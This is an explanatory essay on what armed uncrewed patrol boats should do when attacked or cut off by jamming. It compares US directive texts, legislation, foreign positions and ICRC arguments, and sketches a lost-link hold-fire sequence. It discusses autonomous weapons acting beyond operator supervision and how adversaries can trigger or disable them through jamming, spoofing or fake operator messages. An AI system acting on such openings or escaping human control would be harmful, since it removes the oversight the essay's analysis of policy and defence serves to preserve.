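# What autonomous weapons should do when attacked: fallback rules, their limits and their assurance

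## Rules of engagement and what an attack changes

Rules of engagement are a military command's orders on when, where, against whom and with what force its units may fight. Armed forces wrote them for people, but several navies now also operate uncrewed armed boats. Someone has to decide in advance on each boat's fallback behaviour, which is what it does by default if it is attacked, loses contact with its operator or meets a situation its orders do not cover.

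Suppose an armed uncrewed patrol boat is escorting a crewed supply ship through a strait at night. It carries a gun, a few missiles, a radar, cameras and a loudspeaker, and an operator aboard the ship watches its camera picture over a radio link. The picture begins to freeze. The operator's messages arrive late, then in pieces, and nobody can tell whether an enemy is jamming the link or an aerial has come loose. Two small craft leave the coast and head for the ship, and one fires a burst that hits the patrol boat. The boat can turn away, call out a warning, shoot back or hold its course, but somebody chose its response months earlier without knowing these circumstances.

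The case is invented but resembles recent events. On 12 July 2026 US forces sent three uncrewed Corsair boats into the Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas, the first American use of sea drones in combat. The Corsair is 24 feet long and can run autonomously or under remote supervision, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz* (2026). Those three were one-way weapons, not escorts, but Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reports that in October an American carrier strike group sailed with an uncrewed surface vessel whose type and payload the navy did not disclose. Cazalet's *The first USV duel* (2026) describes an engagement between a Ukrainian and a Russian uncrewed boat in the Black Sea.

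### Orders, law and policy

Governments and their senior commanders issue rules of engagement. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves the Standing Rules of Engagement and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. They apply to US forces abroad in peace and war, and commanders tailor them to a mission with "supplemental measures". The public version, instruction 3121.01B, dates from June 2005. The Department of Defense (2023) released it under the Freedom of Information Act with many passages blacked out. The enclosure on the general principles of self-defence is unclassified and readable in full, and its drafters meant it for developing common rules with allies. The department withheld most of the classified appendix that follows, which covers self-defence policy and procedures.

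The other main public text, the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), is a menu of numbered rules that any country can choose from and fill in. Its four drafters came from the British, Canadian, Australian and American armed forces, but it does not commit any of those governments. Rules of engagement are guidance to troops in some countries and binding commands in others. According to the handbook, states generally classify the rules for a real operation along with the operation's plan. The claims here about these two texts therefore cover only published rules or a published proposal, and people outside the services don't know what today's classified orders add for crewed ships or drones.

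Rules of engagement differ from the law of armed conflict, the body of treaty and custom that binds every party to a war. The law requires a commander to distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions, and refrain from any attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. A government cannot exempt its forces from these duties, but it can, for policy reasons, order them to do less than the law allows, and this is much of the purpose of rules of engagement. A commander may, for example, forbid every attack in which any civilian damage is foreseeable, although the law would tolerate some. A patrol boat could therefore comply with the law and still break its orders, for instance by firing a warning shot when its command had forbidden warning shots.

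### Hostile act, hostile intent and the duty to defend

Outside war, few things change what a unit may do as much as an attack. Under the Standing Rules, a hostile act or hostile intent triggers this change. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has designated for protection. It also includes force used directly to stop US forces from doing their job. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. The person on the scene, at whatever level of command, judges whether a use of force is imminent from all the facts known at the time.

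The burst that hits the patrol boat is a hostile act under any interpretation. Judging hostile intent in the minute before is harder. Two small craft closing on a ship at night may be attackers, smugglers, or fishermen whose nets lie beyond it. The American drafters warned that no list of actions will define hostile intent in every case. They still gave examples for ships, but censors removed them. Cole and colleagues provide a public list: aiming weapons, taking up an attack profile, closing to within weapon range, illuminating a target with radar or laser, passing on targeting data, laying mines, and ignoring queries and warnings. They ask for evidence of both capability and intention. They also suggest ways to test the other side's intentions, such as hailing it or altering course to see whether it follows.

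A response to a hostile act or hostile intent must be necessary and proportionate. In the American text, necessity lasts only while the other side keeps attacking or threatening. Proportionality allows enough force to respond decisively, even if that is more than the attacker used, but the nature, duration and scope of the force must not exceed what the defence requires. Answering machine-gun fire with a missile can be proportionate if nothing less would end the attack, but firing on craft that have turned for home and no longer threaten anyone is not. Proportionality in the law of armed conflict is a different test, which weighs civilian harm against military advantage. When time and circumstances permit, the defender should warn the other side before using force and give it a chance to withdraw.

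The handbook is stricter on one point. Cole and colleagues permit force in self-defence only when non-forceful alternatives have been exhausted, do not exist or would not be enough. A warship with two hundred people aboard soon meets that condition, but an uncrewed boat may not, because it can nearly always retreat or accept being hit.

Under the Standing Rules, every unit commander keeps an inherent "right and obligation" to defend the unit, and unit self-defence extends to other US forces nearby. The supply ship's captain is therefore both allowed and obliged to defend her ship. Some other states treat unit self-defence as a right without a duty, and some let higher authority restrict it. Within the US, Corn's *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* criticised the way the Standing Rules frame self-defence and called for recalibrating them. Even so, a US commander who set an escort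 never to return fire would still seem obliged to explain how else she meant to protect the ship.

In war, once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, US units may engage it without waiting for a hostile act or hostile intent. An attack by that force therefore gives the patrol boat no new permission to fire, though it may give the boat information about who is out there. An attack matters most as grounds for firing in peacetime and in crises, when nobody has declared a force hostile and a wrong shot may start a war.

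### What people supply and a machine does not

The American rules are deliberately permissive. To accomplish a mission, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic that no superior has withheld. The wording for self-defence is "all necessary means available" and all appropriate actions, although summaries often use the mission wording there too. The practical effect is similar, since both give commanders wide discretion within the limits of necessity and proportionality. Cole and colleagues chose the opposite convention for mission rules. If the rules do not list a measure, commanders must assume that they have no authority to use it except in self-defence.

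Both conventions rely on a reader who notices when the rules don't cover a situation and knows what the omission means. The Standing Rules remind commanders that rules of engagement are a tool that "can never substitute for their sound judgment", and nearly every line depends on that judgement, with phrases like "when time and circumstances permit". An officer understands the phrase, but a machine needs some value for how much time is enough, or another process that yields an answer. It does only what its design provides for or, if it contains a trained model, what the training happened to produce. Where its instructions run out, it does whatever the software does next, which may be to hold the last course, cut the engine or go on tracking the last target, without noticing the gap and becoming cautious. An engineer therefore has to build a permissive or restrictive default into the patrol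 boat's behaviour, whereas for people it is a drafting convention.

The difference is greater when the radio link is failing. Rules for people already allow for broken communications. The Standing Rules contain guidance on defending US nationals at sea in emergencies when there is too little time to consult higher authority or when communications are impaired, and they roughly leave the decision to the commander on the spot. The patrol boat has no commander on the spot. Some of the handbook's rules would not work at all, because a drafter can require a named senior officer to approve a rule's use, and a boat without communications cannot receive the approval.

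How much this matters depends on what the boat may do alone. The usual terms come from the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons:

- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.
- An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an engagement.

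The same boat may change category when its link fails. It is operator-supervised while connected, but losing the connection makes it an autonomous weapon without a supervisor, unless its designers made it fall back to a narrower set of functions.

The US Navy has begun to call such permissions "Delegated Autonomy Levels". Its Fighting Instructions of February 2026, as described in Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026), use these levels to define what a unit, crewed or not, may do independently. The level depends in part on how well the unit can sense the battlespace, understand it and act without waiting for headquarters. Using one scale for destroyers and drones makes administrative sense, but a drone has no captain aboard to interpret its level.

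### Kinds of attack

Even weapon fire, the plainest kind of attack, can be ambiguous. Cole and colleagues suggest warning shots as one way for a force to test another's intentions. A foreign warship that gets no radio answer from an uncrewed boat may fire a few rounds ahead of it for this purpose.

Jamming blocks the boat's radio link or satellite navigation with noise. The public texts do not settle whether jamming alone is a hostile act. The released Standing Rules have a heading for electronic and acoustic warfare, but the page under it is blank, and the handbook does not list jamming among its indicators of hostile intent. If a boat depends on its link, jamming may be the most damaging thing an enemy does in an encounter, and it may also precede something worse.

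False signals are harder to notice, because the boat keeps working but acts on wrong information. An enemy can fake satellite-navigation signals so that the boat misjudges its position, perhaps by enough to enter another state's waters, or can broadcast a false identity. Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *Chinese Destroyer’s Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement*, point out that ships' automatic identification signals do not prove who is sending them.

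In a computer intrusion, someone gains access to the boat's software or control network. Cole and colleagues accept that a cyber operation may be a hostile act even without an explosion, and they would judge it by its severity, immediacy, directness and effects. Their model rule for active defence of a network requires approval from a named authority. An intruder could also rewrite the fallback rules that determine what the boat does when attacked.

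An uncrewed craft can be seized without weapons. In December 2016 China took a US underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it within days. Schmitt and Goddard discuss the incident and ask whether such craft have the immunity that international law gives to a state's ships. The handbook has separate entries for preventing an unauthorised boarding and for recovering property afterwards, and the options in each range from no force to deadly force. Under the Standing Rules, a foreign force that uses force to disrupt the recovery of specified US government property at sea commits a hostile act, but the prescribed responses begin with a radio message telling the other ship whose property it is and asking it to stand clear.

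An attempt to seize the boat raises the question of whether it counts as part of the force or as equipment, which also arises in the other cases. Under the handbook, using deadly force to protect property counts as self-defence only where losing the property would put lives in imminent danger. Otherwise it needs separate permission. The patrol boat is property when it is alone on the open sea, but when it is between an attacker and the supply ship, it helps keep the crew alive. The 2005 American text covers attacks on US forces and on designated property but does not specify which category a drone belongs to.

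Opponents already seem to distinguish between crewed and uncrewed targets. Altman and Rogoway argue that destroying an obviously uncrewed boat is much less escalatory than destroying a crewed one, and that in times of tension adversaries already shoot at aerial drones while leaving piloted aircraft alone. In their own example, on 15 June 2026, a 12-foot commercial drone boat called Lightfish came within several hundred metres of a Chinese destroyer north-west of Luzon, in the Philippines, and the destroyer altered course and watched it without firing. But if they are right that the threshold for attacking uncrewed vessels is lower, an uncrewed escort will face attacks that a crewed one would be spared.

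### Possible responses

Several of the boat's options involve no shooting. It can evade by turning, speeding up or laying smoke. It can return home, which protects the boat but leaves the ship without its escort and depends on navigation that the enemy may be falsifying. It can shut down, which guarantees that it will hurt no one but makes it easy to capture. The Standing Rules provide a precedent for such choices in their treatment of satellites, which also have no one aboard. Any commander who controls a space asset may defend it by passive action, which includes manoeuvring it, re-orienting it or turning it off. Where force is necessary, the preferred effects are local, temporary and reversible.

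The boat can also warn the other vessel. In the handbook's standard wording, the ship gives the other vessel's position, course and speed, tells it that it is "standing into danger", and asks it to identify itself or turn away. Recording that message is easy, but interpreting silence afterwards is harder, because a failure to answer may be evidence of hostile intent or may mean that jamming has blocked the channel.

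The boat can respond with weapons in two ways. It can shoot down an incoming missile or drone, which usually carries no one. Or it can strike the attacker, which means deciding which of two craft fired, firing on people, and perhaps sinking a vessel of a state at peace with its own country.

Finally, the boat can continue its mission. For an escort, that may only mean keeping station between the small craft and the ship, but a boat on its way to attack a harbour would carry out the attack with nobody able to call it back.

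## What published rules require of a system under attack

No major military power appears to have published a rule specifying which of these responses an armed machine should use. The closest public text is US Directive 3000.09, which governs how the Pentagon designs, approves and uses weapons with autonomous functions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January of that year.

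The directive binds the people who develop and buy weapons as well as those who use them. Its only requirement on when to fire is that users follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. It does not cover unarmed platforms, mines or cyber capabilities, so it does not apply to an unarmed surveillance boat that comes under fire.

The Department of Defense's directive treats enemy action mainly as a cause of failure. Its glossary lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and cyberattack alongside coding errors and operator mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted a similar list, including "communications degradation", when the first version came out. Designers must reduce both the likelihood of such failures and the damage they do, meaning unintended engagements. The 2023 glossary explains that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable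 level while still meeting the mission's objectives, so the requirement is not a preference for holding fire. Reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets" is expressly not the aim.

### The two American texts compared

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | Selects and engages targets without further intervention by "a human operator" | Same, with "an operator", which the glossary defines as a person |
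| Human judgement | Design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Same words |
| Engagement that overruns its limits | Time limit; the system terminates or seeks operator input | Limits of time, area and other constraints; the system terminates or obtains operator input |
| Lost link, semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform | No engaging of targets that an operator has not already selected | No clause |
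| Supervised defence without senior review | Crewed installations and platforms; no selecting of humans as targets | Adds networked defence and the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels; materiel targets only |

According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the department revised the directive because of advances in technology and changes in its own structure and the security environment, and the core of the directive "remains unchanged". That is a fair description of most of the text, but the last two rows of the table matter a good deal for a system under attack.

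### Losing the link

The 2012 clause required designers to build semi-autonomous weapons aboard uncrewed platforms so that, when communications degraded or failed, the weapon did not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already chosen. If the patrol boat's operator had chosen the leading craft before her picture froze, the boat could keep engaging that craft but could not fire on the other one, even if the other one was shooting.

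The 2023 text contains no such sentence, but its definitions may have nearly the same effect. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only what an operator has selected, are exempt from the directive's senior review if they have no mode in which their makers intend them to work as autonomous weapons. A boat with a lost-link mode in which it picks its own targets is therefore an autonomous weapon system under the directive, however closely its operator controls it while the link is up. Adding the mode to an existing boat through a software update counts as modifying a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

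Unless another exemption applies, senior officials must then approve the boat twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Regional commanders may not adapt a boat to work this way on their own authority.

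So a prohibition has become a requirement to ask permission. This can be weaker in wartime, because the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the review in cases of urgent military need. It can also be weaker in accidents, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its makers intend. A boat that starts choosing targets through a software fault after its link fails still counts as semi-autonomous. The 2012 clause specifically required designers to guard against this. The general duty to minimise failures still covers the fault, but much less specifically.

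Under either version, an operator may select a single target or what the Department of Defense calls a "specific target group", which can be a particular flotilla of enemy vessels but not a type of vessel. An operator who designates the two approaching craft before the link fails has authorised the boat to engage both, and the boat remains semi-autonomous while it does so. Designating every fast attack craft of a certain model is not a valid selection, and a boat acting on that instruction is choosing its own targets.

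Why the drafters dropped the clause is unclear, and the department's stated reasons for the revision do not explain it. They may have thought the definition made it redundant, or they may have wanted room for boats and drones that can fight through jamming. The department's practice gives outsiders little evidence for either explanation. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Lawmakers have drafted a provision, summarised in the legislative database ETO AGORA, that would require the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, with its reasons and expected duration, but the details could go into a classified annex.

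### Engagements that overrun their limits

Once shooting has begun, the Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires a system to complete the engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. The 2012 version said "seek" instead of "obtain", which is less strict because a boat could seek input and get no reply.

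With the link down, the weapon can only end the engagement. Suppose the commander allowed the patrol boat ten minutes and a two-mile box around the supply ship. If the leading attack craft leaves the box in the seventh minute, damaged but still firing, the boat has to end the engagement. This limited rule of holding fire is the closest the published American rules come to a fallback for a weapon that has lost contact.

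The rule governs only an engagement already in progress. It does not settle whether a boat out of contact may open fire, how the boat should manoeuvre after it stops firing, or whether it may begin a new engagement once it returns to the permitted area. The commander sets the area and time limits, so if both were large enough, a boat could go on firing for hours without contact and still comply. The rule also applies to semi-autonomous weapons and to systems that skip the senior review. The urgent-need waiver does not remove it, because that waiver covers only the review and its criteria.

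### Defence that needs no senior review

The exemptions from senior review indicate which uses the drafters regarded as routine. One covers operator-supervised systems that defend crewed installations and platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which arrive too fast or in numbers too large for people to handle one at a time. The automatic guns that shoot down missiles close to a warship are a familiar example. Under the 2012 text, the weapon had to be aboard the platform it defended. The 2023 text adds networked defence, in which the weapon can be somewhere else. The patrol boat would fall into this category if it shot down a drone heading for the supply ship.

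A separate and newer exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend deployed "remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels". The patrol boat therefore doesn't need senior approval for a mode in which it selects and engages any equipment attacking it. Read literally, the Department of Defense's directive sets fewer conditions for defending an uncrewed boat than a crewed one, because this exemption does not mention local defence or time-critical or saturation attacks.

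The two remaining conditions are supervision, which the boat loses when its link fails, and a target that is materiel, meaning equipment. An incoming drone or torpedo plainly qualifies as materiel. A small craft with four people in it is harder to classify. The directive uses the department's general dictionary definition and adds nothing about crewed craft. A program office that read the term broadly could treat the craft as materiel and its crew as incidental.

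The directive does not require a supervisor for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which includes some forms of electronic attack. A boat that responded to jamming by jamming back would therefore face less strict conditions than one that fired its gun, whether or not its operator was still in contact.

These exemptions determine who must approve a design. Ordinary acquisition rules, testing and legal review still apply, and the department must document, before development and again before fielding, that the system fits its category. Permission to fire in a given encounter must still come from the rules of engagement. Neither version of the directive explains how a commander's right of self-defence passes to a boat the commander can no longer reach.

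### The order for a new directive

The 2023 wording of Directive 3000.09 may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive, and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

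As of 5 December 2026, three months after the deadline, no new directive or report of its release appears to be public. The department may have issued the directive without publishing it. The memorandum also called for its own classified annex, due within the same 90 days, so some of the requirements may stay secret in any case.

Two aims of NSPM-11 bear on what a weapon should do when an enemy attacks it or cuts it off, though the memorandum does not prescribe a response. The White House wants AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action. It also wants to prevent any company or adversary from disabling or degrading a system on which American forces depend. A boat that shuts down whenever its link fails is safe in one sense, but an enemy can disable it by jamming the link. The drafters probably had software suppliers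 in mind, since the Pentagon was then in dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use. But the wording also covers adversaries, so a supporter of letting machines fight on could cite it.

Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in June how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether the 90-day deadline allowed enough analysis of the risks. He worried that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause an incident, and that the United States could lose access, bases or overflight rights as a result. The risk of manipulation is a serious objection to any automatic return of fire, because anyone who learns the fixed cue that triggers a weapon can make it fire.

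Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions. CSIS, a Washington think tank, would go further and treat the whole software-driven sequence from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. Since 2023, the American limit on new targets after a lost link has depended on the definition of "semi-autonomous", so a new directive could loosen or restore that limit by changing a glossary entry.

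Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision of American targeting doctrine towards more autonomy, which the military approved in April 2026 but has not released. In it, the military foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas people initiate them now. It also allows that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The reported passages concern the choice of targets and do not include a fallback for a weapon under fire.

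### The Senate committee's bill

Congress may put some of these duties into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included a framework for autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027. The framework keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never had a clear definition (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), and spells out what it should require. Operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene in or stop what it does. The system must give its controllers adequate monitoring data, record how it selected targets, comply with the rules of engagement and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control.

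The committee would write the existing senior review into statute, set testing criteria, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A separate prohibition covers decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's operational testing office would be responsible for checking performance against an adapting enemy, but the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

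The fail-safe duty comes closest to addressing the patrol boat's problem but doesn't solve it. Falling back on manual control is sensible when an operator can reach the machine, but the provisions that Liang describes do not settle what the weapon should do while jamming has cut the link. A strict reader could conclude that the boat must cease fire until its operator regains contact, because a system that fights on alone does not allow supervision. A lenient reader could accept a working override that the operator temporarily cannot reach. The contents list of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) also includes a section on oversight of the Pentagon's rules of engagement, separate from the one on human oversight of the use of force.

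The House committee's version instructs the Pentagon to revise the directive with many of the same issues in mind but leaves more of the detail to the department. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would extend the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change". The directive would then cover decisions made before a weapon leaves port, perhaps including the choice of its fallback.

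None of this was law on 5 December 2026. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, while a motion to take up the Senate bill failed on 14 July, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported after Thanksgiving that the leaders of the two armed services committees were still working on a compromise. If Congress does not pass one by 3 January 2027, both bills lapse and Democrats, who won both chambers in November, start again. The framework could well survive that, because much of it comes from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee.

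### Britain, China and Russia

Other powers have published less, and in more general terms. Britain's main statement is a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which people may exercise either by supervising a system in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. Preset limits still apply when a link fails, so a British boat cut off from its operator could in principle keep fighting within them. The paper does not discuss that case or set rules for responding to attack.

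In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China proposed a test for which ones are acceptable. It called a weapon unacceptable if it is lethal, runs without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and can learn to exceed what people expect of it. An acceptable weapon stays under human control, and people can suspend it at any time. A boat that keeps fighting after losing its communications link is not acceptable by this test while it is out of contact, because people cannot suspend it. It is not necessarily unacceptable either, because China seems to require all five features together. China did not define a category for weapons that fit neither description, and most weapons under jamming would be among them.

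Russia has argued in the same talks that existing humanitarian law is enough and that each state should decide how to control its weapons. It has mentioned methods such as limits on targets, time and area, and the ability to intervene and deactivate. These resemble the American provisions, but Russia has published no requirement to terminate an engagement when intervention becomes impossible. All three governments may have more exact classified orders.

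### The talks in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a measure. Before the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons but left its legal status open, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

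The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise that gives experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations refused the word "negotiate". Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. A proposal from Brazil, Austria and five other states for formal negotiations failed for lack of consensus. Support is broader outside the convention. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for an instrument.

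Press accounts of the conference cover the legal form of an agreement and which weapons to prohibit or regulate, but not conduct under attack. Some of the prohibitions under discussion would still decide particular cases. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. Under such a ban, the patrol boat could shoot down a drone but could not target the gunner in the small craft. Whether it could sink the craft with the gunner aboard would depend on the ban's wording. A News reports that the coalition Stop Killer Robots would also prohibit weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. Negotiators who adopted that wording would have to decide whether it prohibits a weapon whose operator had control at launch but whose link an enemy has since jammed.

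## The case for holding fire until a human answers

The simplest rule for a weapon whose link an enemy has jammed is to hold fire until a person is back in charge. The patrol boat may still turn away, call out a warning, go home or shut itself down. No major power has published such a rule for all its weapons. The 2012 American clause on lost communications came close, but it let a weapon attack targets its operator had already chosen. Anyone arguing for a broader rule has to draw on people who argued for parts of it, and one of the most useful of them would reject the broader rule.

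### A machine has no life to lose

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, compared robots with soldiers who are unsure what they are looking at. Suppose a figure at a window lifts something that may be a rifle. A soldier who waits for a better look may die, so he has a strong reason to shoot first. A robot's commander has no such reason, because the army would lose only a machine. Arkin concluded that armed robots need not put self-preservation first, or have it as a drive at all, and that a commander could sacrifice one without reservation. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* he called the resulting policy "first-do-no-harm" and wrote that robots could take on risk for the sake of civilians, which armies teach soldiers to do but some soldiers find hard in practice.

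The same reasoning applies at sea. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew mistook for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Arkin cites the case as an example of "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. But the crew fired partly because they thought they had only minutes to save their own lives. The commander of an uncrewed ship could have let the aircraft approach and found out what it was.

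Arkin wanted machines to hold back when they were unsure of a target, but he did not conclude that they should wait for permission. He expected them eventually to identify targets better than people do. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, but he thought a ban premature. In a 2017 chapter for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, he listed among the pressures towards autonomy the military's need for robots that keep working when communications fail. His premise that a machine need not protect itself removes one excuse for firing early, but it gives a machine that has correctly identified its attacker no reason to hold fire. It also covers only the machine's own survival, and when the patrol boat waits for a better look, the crew of the supply ship may be at risk.

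### A judgement that nobody can update

The reason for waiting for a person comes from the law of armed conflict, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reads it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC position paper of December 2025, gives the fullest version of the argument. The law places its duties on people, who must judge whether each attack they launch is lawful. Someone who aims an ordinary weapon judges an attack on a particular object at a particular moment, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know what will set it off, or exactly when and where. She therefore has to judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and period in which it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on targets, area and time.

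After activation, attackers must still take every feasible step to call off or pause an attack once they learn that the target is civilian or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The ICRC infers that instructions issued in advance are not a sufficient precaution alone, and that users need to be able to monitor the weapon, intervene and switch it off. The patrol boat's operator can do none of this while the link is down. If she activated the boat in an empty strait and a fishing fleet arrives an hour later, the boat is still operating on a judgement she made before the fleet was there.

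The argument also applies to return fire. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so the boat's return fire is an attack and somebody must be able to answer for it.

For weapons that nobody can supervise or stop, the ICRC wants an effective mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with a backup that deactivates the weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose. It cites as a precedent the 1907 Hague convention on automatic contact mines, which required drifting mines to become harmless within an hour after their users lost control of them.

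The law requires only "feasible" precautions, meaning practicable ones, so a government could reply that the duty to supervise lapses when jamming makes supervision impracticable. The ICRC answers that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot excuse the lack of a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed. If a crewed ship could have done the job with a person watching, the commander may have had to send it. This is a strong answer unless the uncrewed boat was all she had, in which case it is weak.

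The ICRC still does not call for a general rule of holding fire. It asks for supervision "to the maximum extent feasible", and it would tolerate some unsupervised weapons if they attacked only objects that are military by nature, such as warships and missiles, in places without civilians. That might allow a gun that shot down missiles over an empty sea, but it would rule out the patrol boat's gun, because fishermen use the strait and a small craft of uncertain ownership becomes a military target only through what the people in it are doing.

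Many states support the principle behind this, but only in general terms. The ICRC cites a joint statement of October 2022 in which 70 states stressed that humans must exert appropriate control, judgement and involvement when they use such weapons. A government could sign that and still let a boat fight within limits set before launch, as British policy seems to allow. The law of armed conflict also applies only in armed conflict. In a peacetime crisis, the rules on self-defence would govern the boat, and the ICRC's reasoning would apply only by analogy.

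### From lost signal to landing

Drone operators have used defaults of this kind for years, mainly to protect other aircraft and people on the ground. Under the section *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* of the American air traffic rules, a lost-link procedure should include at least a route, orbit points, altitudes, a communications procedure, and places to end the flight if recovery is not feasible.

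One published example, the undated *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, covers the Shadow, a reconnaissance drone. If the Shadow loses its link, it waits 15 seconds, then flies straight to a preset point and circles there at 2,000 feet, or at its mission altitude if that is lower. If the link has not returned after an hour, the flight termination system cuts the engine to protect the parachute, then opens it. The system does not work below 500 feet or above 2,000, which is presumably why the holding altitude matters. The crew must load the whole procedure into the flight plan before launch, so nobody makes decisions while it runs.

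Other machines respond to lost contact in different ways, and the differences would matter more on an armed machine. When a small drone made by Skydio loses contact, it hovers if a pilot was flying it by hand. If it was carrying out an automated task, it continues until a timer expires, then returns and lands. A weapon that followed the same rule while carrying out an attack would keep attacking out of contact until the timer expired, so a hold-fire default has to secure the gun when the timer starts.

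Adapted to the patrol boat, the sequence could run as follows:

1. The boat misses its operator's signal for 15 seconds, treats the link as lost and locks its weapons.
2. For the next few minutes it keeps station beside the supply ship, tries its backup radios and broadcasts a recorded warning to anything that comes close.
3. It moves to a holding point, which the operator chose before the mission so that friendly forces cover it.
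4. After an hour it heads for port or for a friendly warship, using a compass and charts if its satellite position looks wrong.
5. If it can do neither, or if someone seizes it, it erases its codes and software and shuts down.

An authenticated message from the operator would interrupt the sequence at any step. Without authentication, an enemy could pose as the operator and unlock the gun.

The boat needs only a radio and a clock to start the sequence, whereas under any rule for returning fire it must recognise an attack and work out who made it. The sequence also suits the ICRC's demand that users be able to predict a weapon's effects, including how it reacts to spoofing and other countermeasures, because the person who activates the boat knows that it will hurt nobody after 15 seconds of silence.

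### Jamming as an off switch

An enemy can learn the rule too. If the patrol boat's gun locks after 15 seconds of silence, an attacker can lock it by jamming the link for 15 seconds, and can make the escort leave by jamming for an hour. Even without jamming, small craft could approach on several nights, record how the boat responds each time, and attack on the next. An enemy could also wait for the boat at its fixed holding points or along its return routes.

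Some of these problems have remedies, although none restores the use of the gun. Planners can vary the timers and holding points from mission to mission, and can keep the boat beside the supply ship for longer before it leaves. A boat with its gun locked can still put its hull between the attackers and the ship, and it can lay smoke. Jamming also exposes the attackers, because a transmitter strong enough to drown out a radio link reveals its position to anyone with direction-finding equipment, and the ship's crew can treat the loss of contact as a warning.

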